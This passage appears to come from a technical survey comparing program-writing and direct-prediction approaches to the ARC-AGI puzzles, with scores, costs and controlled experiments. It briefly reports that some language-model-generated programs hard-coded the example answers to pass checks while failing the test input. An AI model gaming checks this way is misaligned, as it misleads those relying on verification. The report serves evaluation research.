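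An enumerative solver can fail because its language can't express the rule or because its search never reaches a program that does. *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI* (2024) separates these two causes for GridCoder, a solver in which a neural network guides the search through a DSL. The first version of the DSL could express solutions to only 29 of the public evaluation tasks, so a better search could not have solved the rest. Within those 29, GridCoder was good at finding short programs but too slow to reach many of the long ones.

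### Learned guidance and growing libraries

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, tries to improve the language and the search together. It repeats three steps:

1. For each task, try programs in the order of probability that a neural network assigns them after seeing the examples.
2. Look for fragments that recur in the successful programs. Add a fragment to the library as a new function if this makes the library and the programs shorter in total.
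3. Train the network on the solved tasks, and on made-up tasks that come from running random programs built from the library.

Suppose eight solutions contain the same fragment of five operations. Writing it out each time takes 40 operations. Defining it once as a library function takes five, and calling it eight times takes eight more, for a total of 13. A later task that needs this fragment and two more steps now has a solution three steps long instead of seven. With 50 operations to choose from, that cuts the search from about 780 billion chains to about 130,000.

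This is close to the shared library that Chollet had sketched in 2017. Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder on problems such as list processing, drawing and finding physical formulas, so the original work has no ARC score to compare with the others. *Modular Learning and Reasoning on ARC*, a talk at MIT, describes applying the approach to ARC by writing Core Knowledge into the starting modules and using a network to guide how they are combined. The researchers were also extending the search to run forwards from the input grid and backwards from the output. If a program has six steps and 50 options at each, two three-step searches that meet in the middle try about 250,000 chains, while a single search tries about 15.6 billion. But the backward search has to undo operations, which is easy for a rotation and hard for a crop, because the cropped grid doesn't show what was removed.

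A growing library is also hard to start. DreamCoder learns from the tasks it has solved, so if it can solve very few with its starting language, it has almost nothing to compress.

### Thousands of Python programs

Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 system replaced the DSL with Python and the specially trained guide with GPT-4o, whose prior came from the text and code in its training data. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he reports spending about six days on example prompts, clearer ways to write grids as text, and other adjustments that he tested on the training tasks. The system generated around 8,000 programs per task, including attempted repairs of failed programs, and scored about 50 percent on the public test set. Its leaderboard score of 43 percent came from a smaller run with 2,048 programs per task.

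Accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the number of programs, a pattern that ARC Prize expects of any search with an outside check on its answers. Basic probability shows why. If one program in 1,000 is right for a given task, 2,048 independent samples have an 87 percent chance of including a right one. If only one in 10,000 is right, the chance is 18 percent, and 8,000 samples raise it to 55 percent. If equal numbers of tasks have rates of about one in 100, one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and so on, each tenfold increase in samples solves about the same number of additional tasks.

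*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of Greenblatt's system at about $400 per task.

### Revising the failures

Jeremy Berman's system, described in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, devoted more of its attempts to promising programs. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a generation of Python functions, and their scores on the example pairs determined which ones it revised next. The system wrote at most 500 functions per task and scored 53.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1. Moghe and Chin put the cost at about $29 a task.

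A year later Berman switched from Python to English. Berman explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that xAI's Grok 4 first wrote 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle. If none worked on all the examples, it revised the best five one at a time. If that failed too, it read five of the highest-scoring sets together and wrote five new ones, for a maximum of 40 attempts. The system scored 79.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per task, and 29.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2. English has no interpreter, so a language model has to carry out the instructions on each grid, and a failed check may mean either that the rule is wrong or that the model made a mistake in following it.

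Much of this gain probably came from the stronger model. Eric Pang also used Grok 4 but kept to Python, with a library inspired by DreamCoder that carried useful concepts from one task to the next. Moghe and Chin report that his system scored 77.1 percent on ARC-AGI-1, at an estimated $2.56 per task.

SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, feeds the results of the search back into the language model's weights. It took second place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. The research group Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, summarises the procedure:

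1. An open-weight model writes programs for the training tasks and tries to repair the ones that fail. It then trains on the results and repeats the process.
2. The model writes programs for the test puzzles, checks them on the demonstration pairs, and trains on what it has found.
3. The programs vote on each test output, with the vote depending on how many demonstrations they reproduce.

SOAR can also learn from wrong programs. If a program reflects a grid instead of rotating it, the program is still a correct answer to a different puzzle, one with the same inputs and the reflected grids as outputs. SOAR adds that puzzle to the training data. An ensemble of models, the largest with 123 billion parameters, solved more than 55 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks this way, without writing out any reasoning before the code.

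Trelis argues that retraining at test time helped less than it seems. With 32 samples per task, one large model's score rose from 26 percent to about 41 percent after one round of retraining. But the training programs for that round came from some 6,000 samples, and a search of that size would have found most of the extra answers anyway. Retraining made rare correct programs more common, which is of little use to a contestant who has already found them. A direct predictor avoids this problem because it can train on the example grids immediately, whereas a program writer has to find some good programs first.

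Trelis spent three months trying to extend SOAR to the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and scored 1.67 percent on the semi-private set, a group of hidden tasks ARC Prize uses for testing. Even with the strongest models they tried, the researchers had fully correct programs for only 8 of the 120 public evaluation tasks. Repairing a draft program never worked better than writing a new one. They turned to TRM, the small recursive network that predicts grids directly, and it scored 6.67 percent.

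Moghe and Chin isolated the effect of the loop by keeping the model fixed. They used DeepSeek V3.2 with its extended reasoning switched off and no training on ARC, and tried four ways of using it on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1:

| Method | Solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| A single prompt | 15.5% | |
| A single prompt with structured reasoning | 30.0% | |
| Five "explorers" describe patterns in words, then a "definer" writes and tests Python | 57.5% | $0.25 |
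| The same, but the definer can send out new explorers when its idea fails | 67.25% | $0.62 |

In the version with fixed explorers, feedback from failed tests helped surprisingly little. Removing the definer's chance to fix its code lowered the score by only 0.75 points, while removing its private scratchpad lowered it by 5.75. Going back for new descriptions of the puzzle added nearly ten points. A program built on the wrong idea seems hard to debug into the right one, so a failed check may be most useful as a reason to start again. The public tasks had been online for years and DeepSeek may have seen some of them, but that applies to all four methods and can't easily explain the differences.

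### Coding agents

By late 2026, language models could themselves manage the loop of writing and checking programs. Greenblatt and Berman had scripted every round in advance. A coding agent, which is a language model that can store files and run code, selects its own tests and its next step based on the output.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built from such agents. For each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, several agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, so one agent's mistaken idea doesn't spread to the rest. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate outputs. The entry scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard.

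It ran on four L4 graphics cards for twelve hours, the same allowance Trelis had the year before. Spread over the contest's 240 hidden tasks, that is 12 minutes of one card's time per task. Most of the engineering went into fitting a very large model into the cards' memory. The open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 176 billion parameters, which would need about 350 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, and the four cards hold 96 gigabytes between them. Frieder removed some of the model's specialised subnetworks, known as experts, stored the others at three bits per weight, and trained the compressed model to imitate the original. Records of earlier agent sessions also served as training data for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for sequences of actions that turn out well.

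It is hard to say how much the programs contributed to the score. Frieder credits many design and training choices rather than any single component. The refiner works on output grids, so the submitted answer may differ from a program's output. The models had also become much better at the puzzles in general. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) cites a test in which Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model from the same family, scored 42.4 percent on the semi-private set for $0.45 per task, without the contest's time limit. Frieder's result shows that open models can find and test programs for most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on modest hardware, a year after Trelis could hardly find any.

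### A search with no neural network

Language models bring so much knowledge to a puzzle that it is hard to tell what the search contributes. Case and Danger built a solver, AlexNot, without a neural network. It writes symbolic programs that a person can read, using a compression score, an evolutionary search and a set of hand-written pattern-matchers.

The score favours programs that compress the examples well. In its standard form, such a score works like CompressARC's, with a program in place of the network:

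cost = bits to write the program + bits to correct its errors

Case and Danger likewise count error and complexity, and add two more preferences for simplicity, which they base on language and perception.

If the example outputs are 10 by 10 grids, identifying a wrong cell takes about 6.6 bits and giving its correct colour takes another 3.2, so each error adds about 9.8 bits. After one example, a 40-bit program that gets three cells wrong in every output has a total of about 69 bits, which is a better score than that of a 90-bit program that makes no mistakes. After three examples, the flawed program's total rises to about 128 bits, and the exact program scores better. The score therefore treats a few wrong cells as noise until there are enough examples to justify a longer program.

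The compression score can also guide an evolutionary search. A pass-or-fail check gives the same score to a program that gets one cell wrong as to one that prints nonsense. The compression score improves when a single cell is fixed, so the search can keep the better program and continue altering it. This works when nearly correct programs produce nearly correct outputs, as they often do in grids, and would fail on a problem like parity, where they don't.

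AlexNot works on many hypotheses at once. The pattern-matchers encode Core Knowledge and suggest which changes to try. For example, a matcher that detects a symmetrical output could propose a reflection, so the search doesn't have to find one by chance. AlexNot ends with a weighted collection of programs, which gives a probability for each candidate answer. These probabilities are useful in a contest that allows two attempts.

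AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 tasks in the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, or 13.33 percent. It used 30 seconds of processor time per task, which Case and Danger price at $0.000035. The third-placed team in the 2025 contest had scored 12.6 percent on the private tasks at 20 cents each, more than 5,000 times as much. The comparison somewhat favours AlexNot, because people who design pattern-matchers can look at the public tasks but not the private ones. However, the designers of ARC-AGI-2 had removed the puzzles that brute-force search could solve, so the 16 tasks were probably not just easy ones carried over from the first version.

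On the contest's hardware, AlexNot processes all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes, which left almost all of the twelve hours for NVARC, the neural system it was paired with. Their joint score of 31.53 percent is from the leaderboard, while NVARC's own 24.03 percent is from the private set, so the difference between the two doesn't measure AlexNot's contribution. A second version, AlexNot-ODE, recovers differential equations from small, noisy sets of measurements in physics, biology and business, so AlexNot's compression and search can be useful outside coloured grids.

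| System | What it searches | Source of the prior | Compute per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, 2020 | Chains of up to four grid functions | 142 functions of Wind's choosing | Processor time within the contest limit | About 20% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | Python | GPT-4o and hand-made prompts | 2,048 programs in the leaderboard run | 43% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| Berman, 2024 | Python | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Up to 500 programs, $29 | 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 |
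| SOAR, 2025 | Python | Open models, retrained on their own programs | About 6,000 samples per round | Over 55% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| Berman, 2025 | English instructions | Grok 4 | Up to 40 attempts, $8.42 on ARC-AGI-1 | 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Case and Danger, 2026 | Symbolic programs | Hand-written pattern-matchers | 30 processor-seconds | 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Frieder, 2026 | Programs written by agents | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with further training | About 12 minutes of one graphics card | 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 |

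The scores come from different sets of public and hidden tasks, so small gaps between them mean little.

### Who supplies the knowledge

It is tempting to say that all these systems learn a rule from about three examples. That is true of the last step only.

Michael Hodel, who later competed with the MindsAI team, wrote an ARC DSL with 160 basic functions. According to Agemo's *Summer of ARC-AGI Part 1*, he made them by hand over several months so that combinations of them would solve the 400 training tasks. Naming four functions from a list of 160 takes about 29 bits, so a rule that chains four of them looks very simple. The same rule in plain Python might run to dozens of lines, because it would need code to find objects and compare their shapes. The DSL version is shorter because Hodel had already written that code into the functions before the solver saw any puzzles. Under Chollet's formula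 for intelligence, that code would count as a prior.

Such a DSL can express solutions to many tasks its author didn't design it for. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses a DSL that came with human-written solutions to the 400 training tasks. The researchers showed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro five of these solutions at a time and asked for five programs for each of 392 evaluation tasks, which come from the other half of the benchmark. They got correct programs for 361, so the DSL can express solutions to at least 92 percent of those tasks. This isn't a contest score, because the researchers kept only the programs they knew to be correct, and Gemini's training data may have included the public tasks. But it suggests that a good DSL can capture general ideas about grids, and that early solvers might have solved many more tasks if their search for programs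 had been better guided.

When programs are written in Python instead of a DSL, the prior knowledge is in the model rather than the language. Python has no built-in function for finding shapes, but GPT-4o had seen a vast amount of code and could write one on request. Prior knowledge is easier to inspect in a DSL, because a sceptic can read Hodel's 160 functions in an afternoon, whereas nobody can read through a language model's training data and judge how much of ARC it prepared the model for. But a DSL's author has to start again for a new kind of problem, and a language model that knows Python doesn't.

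Both arrangements support the claim that, once someone or something has supplied suitable building blocks, a search can combine them into a rule that fits three examples and verify the fit. Neither supports the stronger claim that program search by itself makes learning efficient. AlexNot comes closest because it needs almost no training data, but people wrote its pattern-matchers for this kind of puzzle.

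Trelis wondered whether ARC-AGI-2 was difficult partly because the solutions had to be written in Python. Some puzzles depend on irregular shapes that are easy to describe in words but hard to specify cell by cell. One of the two researchers wrote a program for an evaluation puzzle by hand and found it much harder than solving the puzzle. But Pang, using Python, and Berman, using English, both scored nearly 30 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with the same model, which suggests that the choice of language wasn't what limited their scores.

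### When many programs fit

Checking programs against the examples rules out those that fail but can't distinguish among those that pass, some of which are worthless. Trelis found that between 5 and 20 percent of the Python programs in its experiments had the answers written into them. The worst listed each example input with its output, like the lookup table in the toy task. These programs passed the check but usually gave no sensible output for the test input.

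Programs with hard-coded answers were difficult to filter out. Some spread the answers across several separate blocks, which a simple text search missed, and language models were poor at spotting them. The researchers eventually trained a small classifier and used it to reduce, but not eliminate, the votes of suspected programs, because a program with partly hard-coded outputs was occasionally right.

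More often, a false positive implements a real rule, but the wrong one. The usual remedy is to take a vote on the test output among all the programs that pass, which helps for the same reason as in direct prediction.

On ARC-AGI-1 this selection works well. Moghe and Chin had five candidates for each puzzle and ranked them by how many examples they got right. This ranking achieved about 95 percent of what perfect selection could have achieved with the same candidates. When the system failed, nearly always no candidate was right. This fits the earlier point about large outputs, since a wrong program is unlikely to match three whole grids by chance. Li and colleagues found a false-positive rate of about 9 percent for their program writer, which is high enough to lower a contest score, but the check is still useful.

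Checking programs is also difficult in practice because nobody can tell in advance whether an unfamiliar program will stop or how much memory it will use. A time limit stops endless loops, but Trelis never fully solved the memory problem, and its runs kept crashing.

### Asking for another example

When several programs fit, one more example may settle the matter, provided it is the right one. Chan and Cotterell's interactive method, whose theoretical guarantee came up in connection with the Occam bound, looks for that example as follows:

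1. Draw a set of possible inputs, and have a language model write programs that fit the examples so far.
2. Run the programs on all these inputs and group together those that give the same outputs throughout. Each group gets a probability from the language model.
3. Ask about the input whose output is most uncertain, given these probabilities.
4. Remove every program that predicted a different answer. If too few remain, ask the model for more.
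5. Stop when one group has more than half of the total probability, and return a program from it.

In the toy task, three rules fit the lists (4, 7, 1) and (2, 9, 5): the largest number, the middle number, and the sum of the first and last numbers plus 2. Suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. Asking about (1, 5, 2) would give no information, because all three rules give 5. Asking about (2, 6, 1) would separate only the addition rule from the others, and would give 0.72 bits of information on average. On (8, 3, 6) the rules give 8, 3 and 16, so the answer would distinguish all three and give about 1.5 bits on average.

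Because of the stopping rule, overconfidence can make the method stop too early. If the model had given "largest" a probability of 0.6, the method would have stopped immediately, without asking any questions.

The advantage over random examples grows with the accuracy required. It takes 60 random examples to be confident that a rule is 95 percent accurate, and about 300 for 99 percent. Chan and Cotterell's learner also needs more inputs for the stricter standard, but it has to query only a few of them. However, a larger set of inputs splits the programs into smaller groups. In the experiments, this made the learner identify the right group less often, though its answer was more reliable when it did.

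Chan and Cotterell tested the method on hidden Python functions from CodeARC, a benchmark unrelated to the ARC puzzles. The learner starts with one or ten examples and may see up to 30 in total. Compared with the agent that chose its own questions, the method improved accuracy most with Olmo3-7B, from 11.3 to 33.2 percent when the learner started with ten examples. The largest reduction in examples used was with Qwen2.5-7B, from an average of 19.5 to 9.0, and accuracy also improved. With Ministral-8B, the method was less accurate than the agent, scoring 17.0 percent against 23.9 percent when the learner started with one example.

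Choosing questions carefully made the learner faster, but its final accuracy was about the same as with the best of the simpler ways of choosing. Each carefully chosen question guaranteed between 0.70 and 0.99 bits of information, depending on the model, compared with 0.31 to 0.52 for questions picked at random or for variety. The method also moves effort from the person answering to the computer. It made 32 to 78 calls to the language model per problem, compared with 5 to 10 for the agent.

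When the learner started with one example, between 34 and 63 percent of runs, depending on the model, settled on a wrong program. In another 13 to 49 percent, the model never wrote a program that fitted the examples. Wrong programs that fit are a much bigger problem here than in Moghe and Chin's work on ARC. The language models were smaller, but the tests also differ. CodeARC's examiner searches for any input on which the learner's program goes wrong, while an ARC puzzle tests it on one or two grids, so a program that would fail on many others can still get full marks.

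## Comparisons with the same data and the same network

Contest scores can't show whether writing a program helped, because contest entries also differ in their models, training data and running time. A controlled comparison trains the same kind of network on the same problems, once to write programs and once to produce outputs directly. The first large comparison of this kind used spreadsheet tasks and came two years before ARC.

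### Spreadsheet strings

Devlin and colleagues tested their two networks, a program writer and a direct predictor, on 205 tasks from real Excel spreadsheets. Each task had ten input-output pairs. The networks were given four and had to supply the outputs for the other six.

Both networks were LSTMs, an older design that reads text one character at a time. They were nearly identical except that the direct predictor had an extra part for reading the new input. There were only a few hundred real tasks, too few to train on, so the researchers trained both networks on random programs from the program writer's language, with random strings as inputs.

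The program writer got all six outputs right on 81 percent of the tasks, and the direct predictor on 53 percent. Nearly all of this gap came from checking programs against the examples. The network proposed its 100 most probable programs, and the system kept the most probable one that reproduced all four examples. When the network could propose only one program, it did about as well as the direct predictor. Even a stronger version of the program writer reproduced the examples only about half the time on its first try. Generating more candidates didn't help the direct predictor, because the examples couldn't be used to tell which candidate was right. Choosing the shortest program that fitted the examples, instead of the most probable one, did no better.

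The size of the gap also depends on the measure. When Devlin and colleagues counted single outputs instead of whole tasks, the program writer's lead shrank from 28 points to 10. A direct predictor that gets each output right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, will get all six right only 53 percent of the time. A program that gets one output right usually gets the others right too. The program writer got some outputs right and others wrong on fewer than 10 percent of the tasks, compared with 33 percent for the direct predictor. Counting whole tasks suits someone who wants Excel to fill a column unsupervised, but someone who accepts or rejects suggestions cell by cell may care more about the share of single outputs that are right.

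Checking programs against the examples could fail badly if the examples contain typos, because the right program would not match them exactly. The researchers therefore chose the program whose outputs needed the fewest character changes to match the examples. With this check, each added typo lowered the program writer's score by about two percentage points, much the same as for the direct predictor. Excel's hand-built program search, which required exact matches, scored 92 percent on clean examples and almost nothing after one or two typos.

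### One language model, trained two ways

Li and colleagues applied this design to ARC in 2024. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for both methods because it had already been trained on source code. Using synthetic puzzles, they fine-tuned one copy to write Python programs and another to write output grids.

The puzzles are based on 100 "seeds", which the researchers wrote by hand from ARC training tasks. Each seed has a description in English, a function that turns an input grid into its output, and an input generator, which is a second function that makes new random inputs. In one seed, a blue bar separates two patterns of the same size, and the output marks the cells that are empty in both. Its generator draws two random patterns and puts a bar between them. Each rule needs its own generator because random grids would hardly ever have the structure it requires, such as two patterns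 separated by a bar.

A language model then remixed the seeds. It generated a new description from several existing ones, then wrote both functions for the new puzzle based on the code of similar seeds. The researchers ran the code and discarded puzzles whose rule gave different outputs on different runs, whose grids were too large, or whose rule depended on the digits that stand for the colours. This gave them 100,000 puzzles, each with a known program f.

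The two fine-tuned models minimise different losses, averaged over these puzzles:

transduction loss = E[ −log t_θ(y_test | x_train, y_train, x_test) ]

induction loss = E[ −log i_θ(f | x_train, y_train, x_test) ]

Each loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the right answer, which is one grid for the transductive model and the text of the program that generated the puzzle for the inductive model. Training therefore penalises the inductive model for an equally correct program that is worded differently.

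At test time, the inductive model wrote 2,048 programs per puzzle, and the researchers picked among those that fitted the examples. The transductive model used a beam search, which kept the 20 most probable partial grids at each step. The combined system used a program's answer if any program fitted the examples, and otherwise used the transductive model's prediction.

### Different puzzles solved

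On the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the inductive model scored 11.07 percent, the transductive model 13.50 percent, and the combination 19.50 percent. These scores correspond to about 44, 54 and 78 puzzles, so the two models can have solved only about 20 of the same puzzles, less than half of each model's total.

Two training runs of the same model would also solve somewhat different puzzles by chance. To rule out chance as the explanation, Li and colleagues trained many program writers and direct predictors with different random seeds and compared which puzzles each model solved. Models of the same kind solved similar sets of puzzles, but there was no strong correlation between the two kinds. They put the probability of this pattern arising by chance below 0.004.

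Which route did better depended on the training puzzles. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions instead of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the inductive model rose to 18.78 percent and overtook the transductive one, which rose only to 15.25 percent. The puzzles were richer, but there were no more of them. Anyone claiming that one route is better "on ARC" therefore needs to specify the training data, even when both routes share it.

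Li and colleagues also found that adding more synthetic puzzles kept improving both models, while adding more hand-written seeds soon stopped helping. They suggest that each seed contributes a few basic concepts and that a few dozen seeds cover most of those concepts.

### More training and more search

To scale up, the researchers wrote seeds for 60 training puzzles that their models still failed, then generated 200,000 puzzles from all 160 seeds. Their largest set, with 400,000 puzzles, added their earlier synthetic data and 100,000 examples from another source that only the transductive model used. They also gave the transductive model test-time training and reranking, a vote across altered copies of each puzzle. They had the inductive model generate up to 20,000 programs per puzzle and took a majority vote among those that fitted the examples.

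| Training puzzles and test conditions | Writing programs | Predicting directly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, descriptions by GPT-4o-mini | 11.07% | 13.50% | 19.50% |
| 100,000, descriptions by GPT-4 | 18.78% | 15.25% | 26.50% |
| 200,000 | 30.50% | 19.25% | 37.50% |
| 200,000, with test-time training for direct prediction | 30.50% | 29.75% | 43.25% |
| 400,000 | 38.00% | 29.13% | 47.88% |
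| 400,000, with test-time training and reranking for direct prediction | 38.00% | 43.00% | 56.75% |
| Reduced version, public puzzles | 14% | 32.25% | 36.5% |
| Reduced version, hidden puzzles | 4% | 18% | 19% |

Only the two rows with 100,000 puzzles come from the matched experiment. In the later rows, each approach gets extra help suited to it, and which one scores higher depends on that help. With 400,000 training puzzles, program induction scored nine points higher than transduction before the transductive model got its extra help, and five points lower afterwards.

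Program induction and direct prediction continued to solve different puzzles. Together they scored 56.75 percent, so program induction must have solved at least 55 puzzles that direct prediction missed, and direct prediction at least 75 that program induction missed. The combined score is close to the average person's 60.2 percent. Akyürek and colleagues' stronger test-time training later increased the overlap between the puzzles the two methods solved.

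The last two rows come from a version small enough for the contest's computers, with fewer than 400 programs per puzzle, a beam of three and no test-time training. The inductive model's score fell from 38 to 14 percent on the public puzzles, and was only 4 percent on the hidden ones. The first drop would be expected, since the model drew about fifty times fewer samples. The further drop on the hidden puzzles must have another cause, because the number of samples was the same. The transductive model's score also fell on the hidden puzzles, but proportionally less, from 32.25 to 18 percent. If the hidden puzzles are less like the training puzzles than the public ones are, correct programs will be rarer among the samples, and a small sample will miss them more often.

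Sampling more programs also increases the chance of finding one that fits the examples by luck. Li and colleagues found that about 9 percent of the programs that fitted were false positives. One of them reproduced every example but got the test grid wrong. It chose a shape's colour by counting the purple cells in the grid, with yellow for up to ten, green for 11 to 20, red for 21 to 30 and orange above that. On about half of the puzzles with any false positives, the right programs outnumbered the wrong ones, so a majority vote would choose correctly. The 9 percent is an average over programs, so easy puzzles count for more because they yield many programs that fit. On a hard puzzle where only one program in thousands fits, the risk that it is wrong may be considerably higher.

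### Counting, shapes and human difficulty

Li and colleagues used ConceptARC to see which concepts suit each method. ConceptARC is a set of ARC-style puzzles that its designers grouped by concept, such as "sameness" or "above and below". Programs did best on concepts such as counting, while direct prediction did best on judgements about shape, such as whether a figure is more horizontal or vertical.

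Counting takes only a short loop in Python, but a rule for judging whether a figure is horizontal or vertical is harder to write. A program might compare the figure's width with its height, which works for a plain rectangle. It can fail on a thick bar eight cells wide and three cells tall with a thin stalk rising seven cells from it. The whole figure is ten cells tall, so the program classifies it as vertical, though most people would probably still call it horizontal. Someone could write a better rule that weighs every cell, but would then have to decide how to treat the next odd figure. A network can learn the judgement from many examples without anyone writing a rule.

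The transductive model did better overall on ConceptARC. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the puzzles never combine concepts, so programs lose one of their main advantages. If so, programs should do relatively better as puzzles combine more steps. ARC-AGI-2 was designed to have such puzzles, but this experiment predates it.

The researchers also divided the 400 evaluation puzzles into five equal groups according to how many people had solved them. Both models and their combination did better than people on the hardest fifth and worse on the easiest. So although the combined score is close to the human average, the models' strengths differ from people's. Some rules are short in Python and learnable by a transformer but hard for people to spot. Others are obvious to people but hard for the models, presumably because they depend on background knowledge missing from the seeds and their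 remixes.

### Why the two should agree

Li and colleagues found the difference between the routes puzzling, because in theory there should be none. One of their reasons is that statisticians can often rewrite an inductive method as a transductive one. For example, a learner can fit a straight-line rule to its examples and apply it to a new input. It can also skip the rule and add up the example outputs, weighting each by how similar its input is to the new one. With suitable weights, both methods give exactly the same prediction, which is the basis of the "kernel trick".

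The other reason concerns the losses. With unlimited training data and a network flexible enough to represent any function, each loss reaches its minimum when the model reports the true probabilities. The inductive model would give each program the probability that it generated the puzzle, given the examples. The transductive model would give each grid the probability that it is the missing output. Since every output comes from running a program, these are linked:

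t(y | examples, x_test) = Σ i(f | examples, x_test), over all programs f with f(x_test) = y

In the toy task of the first section, if the ideal inductive model gives the programs that return 8 a total probability of 0.6, the ideal transductive model also gives 8 a probability of 0.6. Sampling programs from the inductive model and running them would therefore be the same as sampling answers from the transductive model. Checking the programs against the examples would be pointless too, because the ideal inductive model would never propose a program that fails them.

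The actual models are far from this ideal. The inductive model needed thousands of samples because most of its programs failed. The difference between induction and transduction must therefore come from what a finite network learns from finite data. A model that writes programs can leave counting to Python, while one that predicts the output directly has to count internally. For a judgement about shape, direct prediction may take little computation, while the program would be long.

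If two ideal solvers would agree on every problem, the division between the two routes must come partly from the limits of real solvers. For example, a Python library with a good function for "more horizontal than vertical" would move some puzzles from one route to the other. Retraining with new random seeds can't test this, because it doesn't change the network, the language or the library. The role of solvers' limits casts doubt on a suggestion by Li and colleagues, who compare the two routes to the fast, intuitive thinking and the slow, deliberate thinking that some psychologists distinguish, and propose that the division may come from the problems and not from the solver.

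### What remained unequal

The two models trained on the same puzzles, but with different information about them. The inductive model trained on each puzzle's program, which states the rule, while the transductive model trained only on grids. Devlin and colleagues' networks differed in the same way. Learning from programs is arguably part of the inductive route, but it is possible only where someone can supply the programs. Devlin and colleagues pointed out that a direct predictor could instead train on a large collection of real inputs and outputs, with no programming language, if such a collection existed.

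Li and colleagues' program-writing model also began each answer with a comment that named the concepts involved and described the rule in English, while the transductive model wrote its grid immediately. Some of the apparent benefit of writing a program may therefore have come from describing the rule first. Testing a model that described the rule and then filled in the grid would have separated the effect of the description from the effect of the program.

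The training methods also differed. For most of the inductive training, the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights, while they adjusted all the weights of the transductive model. The effect of this difference is hard to guess, so a gap of two or three points between induction and transduction, as in the matched experiment, is weak evidence about which is better. The finding that they solve different puzzles is better supported, because it held across many training runs.

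The experiment also provides little evidence about how much data each route needs, which is the subject of Chollet's argument. Li and colleagues regard the 160 seeds as the real training data and the hundreds of thousands of remixes as something like dreams, which rework what the system already has. But GPT-4 produced the remixes and Llama was trained on them, and both models already contained knowledge from enormous amounts of text and code.

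Supporters of each route have found some evidence for it in the results. Li and colleagues presented them as a correction both to Devlin and colleagues, who had found programs superior, and to the leading ARC team of the time, which favoured direct prediction with test-time training. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), a defence of deep learning for ARC, describes the same study as strong validation of test-time fine-tuning. The scores support the claim that test-time training helps, since it added about ten points to the transductive model's score. They don't show that it can replace programs, because adding the program writer raised the score by almost 14 more points.

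Li and colleagues concluded that neither cleverer program search nor more data for direct prediction was likely to help much, and that progress needed a closer mixture of the two approaches. Elsewhere in the paper, they took the program writer's improvement with more samples as a sign that smarter search would work well. The second judgement has held up better, since two years later agents that write and test programs were solving most of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

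### Later comparisons

Newer language models have much more prior knowledge, which can reverse the result on spreadsheet strings. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for both routes. In one test of the two, the model wrote programs for induction, and the researchers picked one at random from those that fitted the example. For transduction, the model reasoned step by step and gave the outputs directly. A task counted as solved only if every output was right.

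| Tasks | Random program that fits | Direct prediction, GPT-4o-mini | Direct prediction, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| String transformations | 66.6% | 72.3% | 85.7% |
| Short Python exercises | 70.6% | 35.6% | 59.7% |

GPT-4o-mini wrote the programs in both rows. On the Python exercises, its programs beat even the direct predictions of the stronger GPT-4.1. On strings, direct predictions from either model beat the programs.

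The string tasks gave one example each, where Devlin and colleagues had given four, so checking programs against the examples ruled out far fewer of them. In one task, "Conger, Minnesota(MN)" becomes "State: Minnesota". A program that takes the first word after the comma fits this example, but it turns "Princeton, New Jersey(NJ)" into "State: New". A language model that has learned the names of the states would not make that mistake. Lee and colleagues likewise attribute the result to world knowledge and pattern recognition on the string tasks, and to the algorithmic nature of the Python exercises.

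The percentages cover only tasks for which the model had written both right and wrong programs that fitted the example. This leaves out easy tasks where every program was right and hard ones where none was, so the percentages don't describe string or Python tasks in general. Picking a program at random is a weak form of program induction, and a vote among the programs might have done better.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (Ouellette, 2025) used tasks closer to ARC to test whether transduction and program induction could each combine familiar operations in new ways. The networks trained on 14 tasks, such as flipping a grid, shifting its cells by one column, or turning every coloured cell green. The seven test tasks combined the same operations in ways that were missing from training, with ten puzzles per task and three minutes for each.

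Ouellette's program writer, GridCoder 2, is a small transformer that writes one instruction, runs it, and reads the resulting grid before writing the next. A search explores the most likely continuations until one produces the target. For direct prediction, Ouellette used a contest system that fine-tunes a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on each test task. To keep the comparison fair, he first discarded what the model had learned in pretraining and removed the rotations and reflections that could turn a training task into a test task.

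| Method | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| GridCoder 2, with search | 80% |
| GridCoder 2's network, taking only its most probable instructions | 10% |
| Direct prediction from scratch, test-time training | 10% |
| The same, with all rotations and reflections | 36% |
| Direct prediction, pretrained, all rotations and reflections, no test-time training | 50% |
| The same, with test-time training | 90% |

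Without search, the program-writing network did no better than direct prediction, as in Devlin and colleagues' experiment. With search, it did far better than direct prediction, but the direct predictor overtook it once its pretraining and augmentation were restored.

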